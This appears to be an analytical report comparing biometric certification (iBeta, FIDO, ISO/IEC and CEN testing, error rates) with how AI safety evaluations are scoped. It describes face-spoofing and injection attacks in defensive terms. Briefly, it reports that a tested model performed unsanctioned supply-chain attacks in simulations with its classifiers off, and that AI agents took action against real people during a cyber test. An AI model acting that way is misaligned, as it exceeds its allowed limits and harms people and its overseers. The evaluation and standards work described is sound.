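# Certification against a stated threat model: what AI safety evaluation can take from biometric testing

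## What biometric certificates and AI safety evaluations are meant to show

To certify a security product against a stated threat model, a laboratory tries a named kind of attack on it, counts how often the attack works, and issues a document that other people can act on without repeating the test. Companies that sell biometric software and devices, which recognise people by face, fingerprint or another bodily trait, have used such laboratories since at least 2019. Developers of advanced AI models also test for misuse and danger, and companies and governments base decisions on the results. But the AI tests have no common format and rarely end in anything like a certificate.

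### A bank, a selfie and a fake

A bank that opens accounts online asks a new customer for a selfie and a picture of an identity document. In a process called biometric verification, software compares the two faces and decides whether they belong to the same person. But Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) point out in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* that an unsupervised attacker can put any altered face in front of the camera, so the bank buys a second piece of software to detect fakes.

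An attacker can try to get past a face check in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a printed photo or a mask. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and replaces its data with false data before the software analyses it. Ngan and colleagues show both attacks in one diagram, each ending at a bank. The attacks look much the same to the bank, because in both cases it receives a face image from a customer's phone. But testing a detector against printed photos does not measure how well it detects injected data.

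### From standard to relying party

The bank could hire people to attack the software with photos and masks, but most banks would rather rely on a test that someone else has run. That test follows a published method, called a standard.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which jointly issue worldwide technical standards as ISO/IEC, publish the main standard. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) contains methods for measuring how well a product detects fakes at the sensor, and rules for reporting the results. It does not cover attacks elsewhere in the system. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN), whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, addressed injection attacks in *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) because no national or international standard for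 them existed.

A vendor that wants a product tested goes to a laboratory such as iBeta, a commercial test house in the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, runs an accreditation programme that audits and approves iBeta's procedures and report templates. The first step is to choose whether to test the fake detector alone, the detector together with the system's quality checks, or the whole system, including the face comparison. iBeta records the exact software version and the device that captures the picture, because the device affects the result. Its testers then present fakes and genuine faces and count the errors on each. If the product passes, iBeta writes a confirmation letter that includes the version and the device, and posts it online if the vendor consents in writing.

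That letter records a conformance test, not a certification. In a conformance test, a laboratory checks whether a product meets set criteria under a stated method. iBeta itself used the word "certification" until a NIST audit in March 2019 ended the practice, and iBeta says the change did not affect its test methods.

A certificate is a formal attestation that the owner of a certification scheme issues on the basis of a laboratory's test. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for its standards for passwordless login, owns a scheme that fits the bank's case because it covers software that matches a selfie to an identity document. Its *Face Verification Certification Process Overview* sets out the steps. The vendor picks a laboratory that FIDO has accredited. Vendor and laboratory write a test plan together, which FIDO's secretariat must approve before testing starts. The laboratory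 then runs the test and sends its report to the vendor and the secretariat, which can approve it, reject it or ask for clarification. After approval, the vendor requests the certificate and pays a fee, and FIDO adds the product to its public database.

The relying party, at the end of the chain, is anyone who acts on the certificate or letter without repeating the test. This could be the bank, an insurer that covers the bank's fraud losses, or a regulator who accepts the document as proof of due care. FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification*, the page that promotes the scheme, is written with "customers, prospects, and auditors" in mind. iBeta has also issued a letter to E.SUN Commercial Bank for the bank's own face software. Here the relying parties are the bank's customers and supervisors.

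People further down the chain often learn little more than the certificate's name and that the product passed. When the FIDO Alliance (2024) launched its certificate, it announced a test of accuracy, bias and "liveness" (whether a real person is present). It now also lists deepfakes and injection attacks among the threats it tests for. A buyer who knows only that a product "has the FIDO certificate" would have to look up which threats the laboratory tested it against, and when.

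NIST also runs its own tests outside this chain. For the 2023 study, Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms for detecting fakes, from 45 developers, on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces. They published error rates for each kind of attack but did not award passes. A bank can use such a study to compare detectors, but it must decide for itself how many errors to accept.

### What a threat model is

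*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, defines a threat model as a description of what the designer assumes an attacker can do to the thing being protected. The description should cover the attacker's information, computing power and control of the system. It identifies the threats the designer is worried about and explicitly rules out others. Designers need to rule some out because nearly every system will fall to an attacker with enough dedication and resources, so a claim of security with no limits on the attacker is almost always false.

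Rescorla and Korver's main example is the internet. Its engineers assume that two communicating computers have not been compromised, and that the attacker controls nearly everything on the connection between them. Engineers can design against that attacker, but Rescorla and Korver consider it extraordinarily difficult to protect the communication once someone has taken over one of the computers, so the usual threat model explicitly excludes that case.

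For both products and AI models, a full threat model states who attacks, by what route, with what resources and to what end. The bank's might describe a lone fraudster with a stolen photograph and a cheap printer, who holds the print up to a phone camera to open an account in the victim's name. If the same fraudster injects the picture instead, bypassing the camera, the threat model is different because the route has changed.

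How well a detector works depends partly on the attacker's purpose. Ngan and colleagues separated impersonation, where the attacker wants to pass for a particular person, from evasion, where the attacker wants to avoid recognition, as a banned gambler might when entering a casino. They tested both tasks on the same fakes. Detectors looking for impersonation generally did better than detectors looking for evasion, so a good result on impersonation does not establish that evasion will be detected as well.

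### Two kinds of AI evaluation

AI developers worry about a different sort of attacker, usually a person who wants the model's help with something harmful, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. To stop this, they build protections that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, calls misuse safeguards. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines them as technical measures that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Some limit what the model will do for a user who has access, and others keep dangerous users from getting access.

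A safeguard evaluation tests whether those protections stop misuse. AISI recommends that the developer begin by turning a rule for users into a requirement for the system. "Users may not use the model for cyber attacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from doing so", preferably with a note of which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them. Of the AI safety evaluations, safeguard evaluations are the most like the bank's test, because in both somebody attacks a defence and counts the failures.

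A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could do serious harm, or help someone do it, if nothing stopped it. The tester gives the model hard questions or tasks from the dangerous field and often compares its score with that of human experts. The bank has no real equivalent of this test, because a fake detector is only a defence, whereas an AI model can also be the source of the harm.

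The meaning of a low score depends on whether the model's safeguards were on during the test. If they were on, a refusal to answer shows that the safeguards worked, but the tester doesn't learn what the model knows. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that results taken only with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once users find a way around them. Even with the safeguards off, a low score may mean only that the testers put too little effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best.

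When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, it switched off the classifiers, separate programs that block unsanctioned cyber activity, to see what the model would attempt without them (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The test examined how the model would behave of its own accord rather than what a malicious user could get from it. Its results describe the model alone, so they don't describe the product that customers use, which has the classifiers running. The same is true of capability tests run this way.

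Estimating actual risk requires both capability evaluations and test attacks on the safeguards. AISI describes a method that combines the results of both with a threat model to estimate how much the safeguards reduce real misuse.

### Who runs the AI tests, and what rests on them

AI safety evaluations are used mostly by the developers themselves. According to McCaslin and colleagues, dangerous-capability evaluations are a key component of AI companies' own safety policies, of voluntary commitments to the White House, and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies publish the results in "model reports" at release and cite them to support claims about how risky a model is. The results therefore bear most directly on the decision whether to release a model, and with which safeguards. That decision is often irreversible for a model that anyone may download.

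Outside checks exist, but they depend on the companies' cooperation. The companies did not choose AISI as an assessor, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) slightly overstates the problem when it argues that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they chose. But AISI can test before release only what developers hand over. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a report that the US government had asked developers not to share unreleased models with AISI, and dropped the request in October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*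 (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents took action against real people during one of them. AISI had resumed most of its testing by the start of October.

In the United States the testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which sits within NIST, so that one agency now has a hand in both biometric and AI testing. Its position is weak. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) adds that officials there were asked to report informally to the White House. CAISSI has not gone silent altogether. In late November it sought public comment on a draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring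 "uplift", the improvement in a person's performance that comes from using an AI model. ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", its term for AI.)

In August, the White House also completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A month later, the government had still not published it (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders who heard that a model had passed could not have looked up what the tests were.

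In the newest arrangement, which came in December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each promised to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

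### Scope, strictness and assurance

People who hear that a product passed a test tend to confuse the test's scope, strictness and assurance. Scope is which attacks the test covered, and on which version of which product. Strictness is how few errors the test allowed. Assurance is the reason to believe that the tester did the work competently and reported it honestly.

The attacks tested, the pass mark and the assurance behind the result can each change independently. iBeta at first put no limit on how often a product could wrongly turn away genuine users, then set one at 20%, and later cut it to 15% for most tests. This made the pass mark stricter without changing the attacks. A harder test level can also have a more lenient pass mark. iBeta's hardest level, which uses the most elaborate fakes, lets a product miss up to 5% of the attacks, while its easiest level allows no misses. NIST's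 accreditation of the laboratory adds only assurance. It gives the bank grounds to trust the count of photos and masks, but injection remains untested.

A truthful result can mislead when it leaves out the scope of the test. "No attack succeeded, at an accredited laboratory" describes strictness and assurance, but not which attacks were tested. A hurried buyer will guess the scope, and will probably assume it includes all fraud.

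AI evaluation has the same gaps in different places. McCaslin and colleagues address scope by asking companies to name the type of attacker, the route to misuse and the AI capability that would enable it. They acknowledge that a company could fully meet their standard with a badly flawed evaluation if it reported the flaws openly, and they say that nobody should use the standard to judge whether a model is safe. The December pledges instead provide assurance through an external auditor, but the commitments that Stan lists don't specify an attacker, a route to misuse or an error rate, so it remains unclear what the auditors will be giving assurance about.

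This report draws the analogy between the two fields from their separate documents, and it may fail in places, most obviously for capability tests, where there is no defence to attack. It still raises two questions. Should AI evaluations state their scope as biometric tests do, one class of attack at a time, with separate error rates for attackers and for legitimate users? And what happens when a relying party overlooks that scope and assumes that a system that passed a test against photographs will stop fraud in general?

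## Which attacks a biometric test covers, and how hard the tester tries

The scope of a biometric test depends on how the attacks enter the system and how much effort the testers put into them. A laboratory can put a lot of effort into a single route, for instance by spending weeks on elaborate masks without ever trying to insert a false image behind the camera.

### Nine points of attack

In its general framework for presentation attacks, ISO/IEC marks nine points at which someone could attack a biometric system, and CEN uses the same numbering. Point 1 is the capture device, which in the bank's case is the customer's phone camera. At point 2, the attacker replaces the captured image before the software extracts facial features from it. The other seven points are deeper in the system, where it processes the image, stores the reference face, compares the two and reaches a decision.

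The main testing standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers only point 1 and excludes any assessment of the system's overall security. A detector could therefore get a perfect score under this standard even if an intruder could get into the product's database and swap the stored faces.

CEN's specification for injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, covers only point 2. A laboratory that follows it presents genuine faces to check that the product still lets legitimate users in, but it does not present photos or masks. The specification also excludes evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the protected chips that hold a device's keys. This is a notable gap because cryptography is one of the main ways to stop someone from tampering with an image between the camera and the software.

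The remaining points mostly fall to ordinary IT security. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rulebook behind the face verification certificate, quotes another ISO/IEC standard to that effect. ISO/IEC (2025) likewise leaves databases and communication channels out of its general standard for evaluating the security of biometric systems. This division is sensible, since a biometrics laboratory has no special skill in testing databases. But a bank would need several tests to cover all nine points, each with its own document.

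Even all nine would not cover every fraud against the bank. A fraudster could show the camera their own face and a forged identity document with their own photograph. The face check would then correctly report a live person who matches the picture. The FIDO Alliance covers document authenticity in a separate set of requirements, outside its face verification scheme.

### How the false data gets in, and what it contains

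CEN divides an injection attack into a method, which is how the attacker gets false data into the system, and an instrument, which is the false data itself. The CEN-based first working draft of ISO/IEC 25456, an international standard, keeps this distinction. In the draft, an "attack type" is one method combined with one species of instrument, so the same deepfake delivered by two methods counts as two attack types.

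In one group of methods, the attacker passes off a false capture device as a real one. In the other, the attacker lets the real camera work but replaces its data before it reaches the software. The instrument can be an unaltered recording (such as an old video of the victim), an altered recording (such as a deepfake), or a wholly artificial sample.

Vendors can defend against the attack method, the instrument, or both. To block the method, a product can check for signs of device tampering or authenticate the camera's data. To catch the instrument, it can prompt the user to do something unpredictable or search the video for flaws common in synthetic faces. The CEN-based draft recommends defending against both but allows for products that defend against only one.

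Under the draft, testers first try to get an injection method working. If they can't do so in the time that the evaluation level allows, they don't need to make any instruments. The product then passes because it kept the testers out, which is what the bank wants, but nobody has learned whether it would recognise a deepfake that did get in. If attackers later find a working injection method, the earlier pass is no evidence about whether the product can detect what they inject. In Biometric Update's sponsored article *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), David Yambay, iBeta's assistant director, says it doesn't matter much which part of a system stops the attack, as long as something does. That is reasonable for judging the product on the day of the test, but less helpful to a buyer who wants to know how well it will resist later attacks.

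The rules for injection testing are still provisional. CEN approved its text in October 2024 as a technical specification with an initial life of three years. After two years, CEN will ask its members whether to make it a full European standard. Yambay calls the specification "a stopgap measure". For the international version, ISO/IEC set up a joint group of biometrics and IT security specialists, because the two professions test differently. According to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* (2025), biometrics specialists estimate from large samples how likely an attack is to succeed, while IT security specialists ask "did I get in or not?"

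The joint group's first draft dates from April 2025. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reported that the standard was still in development in July 2026. ISO/IEC plans to publish it in 2027. In June 2026, iBeta began offering injection tests against CEN's specification, and it intends to add tests against the international standard once that exists. Yambay says that customers were asking for the service and that Europe is moving towards a deadline for vendors to take such a test.

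### The same deepfake by two routes

Suppose a fraudster makes a deepfake video of a victim from a single photograph. Playing the video on a tablet held up to the phone's camera is a presentation attack, which a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3 can include. The FIDO Alliance lists deepfakes shown on a screen among the attacks its laboratories may use. If the fraudster instead feeds the same file into the system, bypassing the camera, it is an injection attack. ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover injection attacks and FIDO excludes them from its presentation tests, so only a test like CEN's would include this one.

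A product that detects a deepfake shown to the camera on a tablet may miss the same deepfake when the attacker bypasses the camera. It may have detected the tablet attack by recognising the screen rather than the synthetic face, and an attack that bypasses the camera has no screen to recognise. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta, director of the testing company CLR Labs, says that the best liveness detectors easily tell when an attacker is using a screen, and that this gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. If he is right, a perfect score against deepfakes on screens may largely measure how well the product recognises screens.

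Some of the presentation result probably carries over to injection attacks. CEN allows a vendor to use a presentation attack detector as part of its defence against injection, and a detector that looks for flaws in the face itself could work against both kinds of attack. But a buyer can't tell how much carries over unless someone runs an injection test.

A claim that a product "has been tested against deepfakes" is therefore incomplete if the route is not specified. ISO/IEC has a proposal for a further standard, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, that would cover deepfakes themselves.

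### FIDO's rule on injection

FIDO's face verification scheme requires the laboratory to attempt presentation attacks but not injection attacks. For presentation attacks, the laboratory makes 14 species of fake for each of 15 volunteers and presents each fake ten times, for a total of 2,100 attempts. For injection attacks, the vendor must document how it protects the product, and the laboratory must verify that the documentation meets the requirement.

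FIDO Alliance is open about this. It describes injection as a distinct threat and says that future versions may include more extensive evaluation, in which the laboratory tries to break in. The rule comes from version 4.1, dated 6 January 2025, which appears to be the latest. Unless FIDO has since tightened the rule, its promotional claim to test for injection means only that a laboratory has found the certificate holder's description of its defences adequate.

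A check of this kind would expose a vendor that had never thought about injection, but it provides little evidence about whether the defences work, and it produces no error rate. The bank would need a separate injection test to get the kind of evidence it already has for photos and masks.

### Attack species

Testers can't try every attack even within a single route, so they work with attack species, which are groups of fakes made the same way that differ only in whose face or finger they copy. All fake fingerprints cast from the same material by the same recipe would be one species.

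ISO/IEC explains why no laboratory can test every possible attack. A fake finger behaves differently depending on its material, age, thickness, moisture and temperature, so a tester could easily define tens of thousands of species of fake with current materials alone. A proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results would not apply to the next new material. A tester can recruit a representative group of human subjects and expect roughly the same error rates from a different one, but nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of fakes.

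The number of species in a test report can also overstate how varied the attacks were, because it depends on how finely the laboratory divides them. The FIDO Alliance counts photos from different makes or models of printer as separate species, and a printed photo with eye holes cut out as another. So six species of simple attack could, in principle, be the same photo printed on six different printers. FIDO has some safeguards against laboratories choosing easy attacks. Its secretariat must approve each laboratory's choices and check that different laboratories use roughly equivalent fakes, and the laboratory must tailor four of the eight harder species to the product's technology.

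A less reassuring rule requires the laboratory to give the vendor its recipes, procedures and materials "well in advance of testing". Advance notice makes the test more predictable for vendors, and perhaps easier to repeat, but real attackers don't give it. A vendor could use the time to train its detector on the fakes the laboratory will use.

The CEN-based draft instead starts with a "security target", a document in which the developer or the laboratory describes the product, the threats it faces and its defences, much like a threat model. At the two levels that involve real attacks, the testers must include some instruments and methods that the security target does not directly list. This better tests whether the product can cope with an attack that its maker did not prepare for.

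### iBeta's three levels

A test's scope also includes how hard the testers try. For presentation attacks, iBeta fixes the effort in advance by limiting time, skill and, at the two lower levels, the cost of materials.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 8 hours per subject or species | 2 to 4 days per subject or species | 7 days per species, 4 days per subject |
| Tester's expertise | None | At least one earlier test on the same body trait, and an understanding of how the product checks for liveness | At least 10 earlier tests on the same trait, and 16 hours of research into attacks on it |
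| Equipment | Items from a normal home or office | Costlier items, such as a 3D printer or a latex or resin mask | Extensive, including hyper-realistic masks and specialised surroundings |
| Limit on material cost | $30 | $300 | None stated |
| Attacks that may succeed | 0% | 1% | 5% |

At each level, iBeta uses six species of attack and tries to keep them as uniform as it can across vendors. When a Level 1 test covers only the liveness check, iBeta aims to present 150 attacks of each species, alternating with 50 genuine presentations. A full Level 1 test takes about 48 hours of work.

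iBeta makes one part of the attack easier for its testers than it would be in real life. Volunteers pose for photos, record videos or sit for a cast of their face, so the testers don't have to obtain these from an unwilling victim. iBeta's reasoning is that willing volunteers yield better fakes, which makes the test more conservative. It also means that the levels measure only the effort of making and using a fake. The effort of getting hold of the victim's face is not included.

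These levels belong to iBeta. ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test and report, but does not rank products as Level 1, 2 or 3. Its chapter on "levels of evaluation" uses the term for how much of the product the laboratory tests, from only the component that detects fakes to the whole system. A product described as having "passed ISO 30107-3 Level 2" has passed iBeta's Level 2, or another laboratory's, in a test that followed ISO/IEC's method. iBeta could redefine its levels without any change to the standard. It added Level 3 testing only in June 2025, at first just for faces (Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up* covered the launch).

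iBeta publishes no reason for setting the loosest limit at its hardest level, but there is a plausible one. Each percentage refers to a different set of attacks. Imagine a detector that stops every printed photo and lets through one in ten hyper-realistic masks. It would meet the 0% limit at Level 1 and fail the 5% limit at Level 3, so Level 3 is the harder test for this product despite its looser limit. If iBeta insisted on 0% there too, perhaps no product would pass, and the level would be useless for telling good detectors from poor ones.

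Because the Level 3 limit is looser, the bank cannot assume that a detector that passed Level 3 would also pass Level 1. A detector that misses one photo in 150 and 3% of the masks would meet the Level 3 limit and fail Level 1. Vendors often take the levels one after another, and the software changes in between. Shufti Pro passed Level 1 in October 2024 with version 1.3.9 of its Android software, Level 2 in April 2025 with version 1.5.4, and Level 3 in April 2026 with version 1.9.8. iBeta's list shows no single version that passed all three.

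A 5% success rate can also be a lot if the attacker may keep trying. If each attempt with a good mask had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give the attacker a 64% chance of getting in at least once. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent, and a mask that fails once may fail every time. But a Level 3 pass does not show that the product stops expert masks altogether.

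### FIDO's Levels A and B

FIDO sorts attacks by time, expertise, equipment and the difficulty of obtaining the victim's biometric data. A Level A attack takes less than a day and needs no expertise, only standard equipment and something like a photo from social media. A Level B attack takes up to a week, or needs a proficient attacker, specialised equipment or data that is harder to get, such as a video of the victim. A Level C attack takes more than a week, or needs an expert with bespoke equipment. If any one factor reaches a higher level, so does the attack. A deepfake made with a cheap tool is therefore at Level A if the attacker needs only one photo, but at Level B if the attacker needs video footage.

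The laboratory tests six species from Level A, eight from Level B and none from Level C. The FIDO Alliance says its tests focus on attacks that require minimal expertise.

iBeta calls its numbered levels similar to FIDO's lettered ones but warns of significant differences. The latex and resin masks that iBeta gives as examples for Level 2 would probably count as Level C under FIDO's rules, which put only paper masks at Level B and masks of specialised materials at Level C. A FIDO test covers more species than an iBeta Level 2 test (14 against six), but the iBeta test includes more difficult ones, so neither result can substitute for the other. FIDO also applies the same per-species error limit to both of its levels, whereas iBeta uses a sliding scale.

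FIDO expects attacks to move down the levels as knowledge of them spreads. In August 2023, for example, it added deepfake videos to Levels A and B. A certificate issued before then could name the same two levels but cover an easier set of attacks.

### Scoring an attack after it succeeds

Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, offers a finer measure of effort called attack potential. ISO/IEC defines it as a measure of the capability to attack a product, given the attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. ISO/IEC's *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems Part 3* (ISO/IEC 19989-3) applies the framework to presentation attack detection. FIDO's levels are related to this measure but simpler. FIDO left out the attacker's knowledge of the product and access to it, reasoning that anyone can buy a sample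 and study it.

The CEN-based draft uses a scoring method for injection attacks that its editors adapted from smartcard evaluation. The evaluator scores each attack on seven factors, once for discovery (the work of creating the attack and showing once that it succeeds) and once for exploitation (the work of repeating it under real conditions). More points mean a more difficult attack. An attack rates as "basic" from 10 to 19 points, "enhanced basic" from 20 to 29, "moderate" or "substantial" from 30 to 39, and "high" from 40. An attack that scores below 10 is too easy to get a rating.

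Here is how an invented injection attack on the bank would score.

| Factor | Assumption | Discovery | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under 7 days to develop, under a day to repeat | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | An expert develops it, a proficient attacker repeats it | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information is enough | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised to develop, standard to repeat | 2 | 0 |
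| Access to the product | Easy | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the victim's face | Unnecessary at first, then moderately difficult | 0 | 4 |
| Human oversight | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 9 |

The attack scores 19 and rates as "basic", one point short of the next band. A trained operator watching each session remotely would add two points for discovery and three for exploitation, and the same attack would rate as "enhanced basic" at 24. If a photo from social media were good enough, the score would drop to 15. The rating therefore depends on the product, on how the bank uses it, and on judgements that evaluators might make differently, such as where proficiency ends and expertise begins.

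Scores also fall over time. Yambay sees this as an advantage, because evaluators can lower the points for expertise when better tools appear, without rewriting the whole scheme. It gives a relying party a reason to check a certificate's date, since an attack that was too difficult to count against the product one year may be easy enough to count the next.

The draft combines these ratings with three levels of evaluation. At the Basic level, the testers carry out no attacks, and the developer can assess its own product and issue a statement that it meets minimum technical requirements. At the Substantial level, the testers use at least ten species of instrument and two injection methods and spend 25 person-days on the evaluation. The High level requires at least 15 species, three methods and 30 person-days. Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks, gives the same numbers of instruments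 and methods for CEN's published specification.

In its presentation tests, iBeta fixes the testers' effort beforehand and counts how many attacks succeed. In an injection test, a single success matters if the testers can reproduce it at least once, and the evaluator then works out how much effort it took. Slides published by NIST call this a "deterministic approach". The product fails if the successful attack is rated at or below the level of the evaluation, but can still pass if the attack is rated above it.

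Suppose a second attack on the bank takes up to a week in each phase and needs experts in several unrelated fields, bespoke equipment and sensitive information from inside the developer's company, while the victim's face is as hard to get as before. The attack would score 43 and rate as "high". A product that fell to it would still pass a Substantial evaluation if it resisted the easier attacks and did not turn away too many legitimate users, but it would fail a High evaluation. The draft calls what remains after the Substantial pass a "residual risk".

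This rule is defensible, since the bank may have no reason to fear an attacker who can recruit such a team. But "pass" then means something different from what it means at iBeta's Level 1, where no attack may succeed. The level numbers are also confusing. iBeta now runs a Level 2 for presentation attacks and a Level 2 for injection attacks, which corresponds to Substantial, and the two scales measure different things. Another laboratory, Ingenium, has its own Level 4, which Biometric Update's *iProov becomes first vendor to achieve Ingenium Level 4* mentions alongside CEN's High.

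A bank would have to read the evaluation report to find out whether a product had passed with a residual risk. Under the CEN-based draft, that report is meant for the public, but the developer may keep it private.

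## Separate error rates for attacks and for legitimate users

A detector that rejected every selfie would stop every attack, but a bank using it could never open an account for a legitimate customer. Laboratories therefore count errors on attacks separately from errors on legitimate users. The two numbers are only useful together, because a vendor can almost always improve one by making the other worse.

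### Five error rates

Most test reports use some of the following five rates. Each is the number of errors divided by the number of attempts.

| Rate | Part tested | Errors | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) | Detector alone | Attacks of one species that the detector takes for genuine | All attacks of that species |
| BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) | Detector alone | Genuine presentations that the detector takes for attacks | All genuine presentations |
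| IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate) | Whole system | Attacks of one species that the system accepts as the target person | All attacks of that species |
| FAR (false accept rate) | Whole system | Impostors who make no effort to deceive, but whom the system accepts | All attempts by such impostors |
| FRR (false reject rate) | Whole system | Legitimate users whom the system rejects | All attempts by legitimate users |

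iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) makes the same division between rates for the liveness check and rates for the whole system.

IAPAR will usually be lower than APCER for the same attack. The detector may classify a mask as a live face even though the mask looks too unlike the victim to pass the face comparison, and this counts as an error only in APCER. The bank probably cares more about IAPAR, since it wants to know how often a fraudster gets in. But IAPAR may be low more because the likenesses were poor than because the detector is good, and a fraudster with a better likeness would then get in more often than the test suggests.

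The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. The FIDO Alliance counts transactions, and the vendor decides how many selfies a user may take in one transaction. A customer who succeeds on the third selfie does not count as a false reject if the vendor allows three. If the system fails to capture a customer's face, FIDO counts that as a rejection, but if it fails to capture a fake, FIDO counts the attack as unsuccessful.

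### FAR and the dedicated attacker

To measure FAR, the laboratory stores the volunteers' selfies and reference photos, then has the software compare each person's selfies with other people's photos. Nobody in this test is trying to look like anyone else, so FAR is not a fraud rate, although it sounds like one. The FIDO Alliance notes that FAR therefore gives no information about how a product would behave under a dedicated attack.

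Suppose a product has a FAR of 1 in 10,000 and no fake detector. A stranger who tries to use the victim's account with their own face will almost always fail. A fraudster who holds up a good print of the victim's photo will probably succeed almost every time, because the print shows the victim's face. The product's IAPAR for printed photos could be close to 100%, and improving the face comparison would not lower it.

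### The operating point

A detector usually produces a score rather than a yes or no. In the 2023 NIST evaluation, the scores ran from −1 (certainly genuine) to +1 (certainly an attack). Whoever runs the detector chooses a threshold T and treats every image that scores T or higher as an attack. Ngan and colleagues compute both error rates from that threshold:

$$\text{BPCER}(T) = \frac{\text{genuine images scoring } T \text{ or higher}}{\text{all genuine images}}$$

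$$\text{APCER}(T) = \frac{\text{attack images scoring below } T}{\text{all attack images}}$$

Lowering the threshold T catches more attacks but also flags more customers, and raising it does the opposite. The chosen value of T is the operating point, and a measured error rate holds only at the operating point used in the test.

Kakao Brain's algorithm kakao-001 shows how much reducing missed attacks can increase false alarms. On one type of attack, it missed 7% of the fakes when its threshold was set to flag 1% of genuine images. Cutting the misses to 1% raised the share of genuine images flagged to 10.5%. Ngan and colleagues suggest limiting false alarms at automated border gates, where nearly all travellers are honest, and limiting missed attacks for access to bank accounts, where fraud is expensive.

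The choice can even reverse a ranking. On the same type of attack, an algorithm called iproov-000 came first of 82 when NIST limited missed attacks to 1%, and joint last when NIST limited false alarms to 1%. At the second setting it missed every attack. The reason is probably that iproov-000 failed to process 1.6% of the genuine images, and NIST treats any such failure as a detected attack with the highest possible score. No threshold on the scale could then bring false alarms below 1.6%, so the only way to meet the 1% limit was to let everything through. (This was a prototype that judged stored images, so the result does not describe the iProov product discussed below.)

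Researchers handle the trade-off by fixing one rate and reporting the other, but they don't all fix it at the same value. *FD-MAD* (2026), on detecting images that blend two people's faces, reports BPCER at an APCER of 1% and 20%. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020) reports it at 10% and 5%, so the BPCERs in the two papers are not comparable.

Some papers also average the two rates. *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026) includes the average for comparison with earlier work, but notes that ISO/IEC deprecated it in 2017. A detector that misses 10% of attacks and rejects no customers has the same 5% average error as one that stops every attack and rejects 10% of customers, though most banks would prefer one to the other.

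FIDO avoids the problem by having the vendor set the threshold before the test. The laboratory keeps it fixed while measuring FAR, FRR and IAPAR, so all three rates apply to the same configuration of the product. Under its biometric certification policy, the FIDO Alliance charges a separate fee for each operating point that a vendor wants evaluated (FIDO Alliance, 2024). If the bank later loosens the threshold because customers complain, the product will have error rates that the laboratory never measured.

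### Why each species needs its own rate

An attacker who finds a fake that works will keep using it, which makes average detection rates misleading. The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) illustrates this with two imaginary systems, each facing ten species of attack. System 1 detects 90% of all attacks, because it catches every attack from nine species and none from the tenth. System 2 detects 85% of the attacks from each species. System 1 has the better average but is less secure, since anyone who learns about the tenth species can get in every time. However, System 1 is the better choice if something else prevents attackers from using that species, so a buyer can't choose between the systems by comparing their averages.

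The same thing can happen with realistic test numbers. Suppose a laboratory tries each of six species 150 times on the bank's product. Five species never succeed, and the sixth, a paper mask, succeeds 30 times.

- Pooled rate: 30 ÷ 900 = 3.3%
- Worst species: 30 ÷ 150 = 20%

For face verification, the FIDO Alliance requires a pooled rate below 4% and a rate of no more than 7% for each species. This product would meet the pooled limit but fail the per-species limit. A buyer who saw only the pooled rate of one success in 30 attacks would not know that paper masks succeed one time in five.

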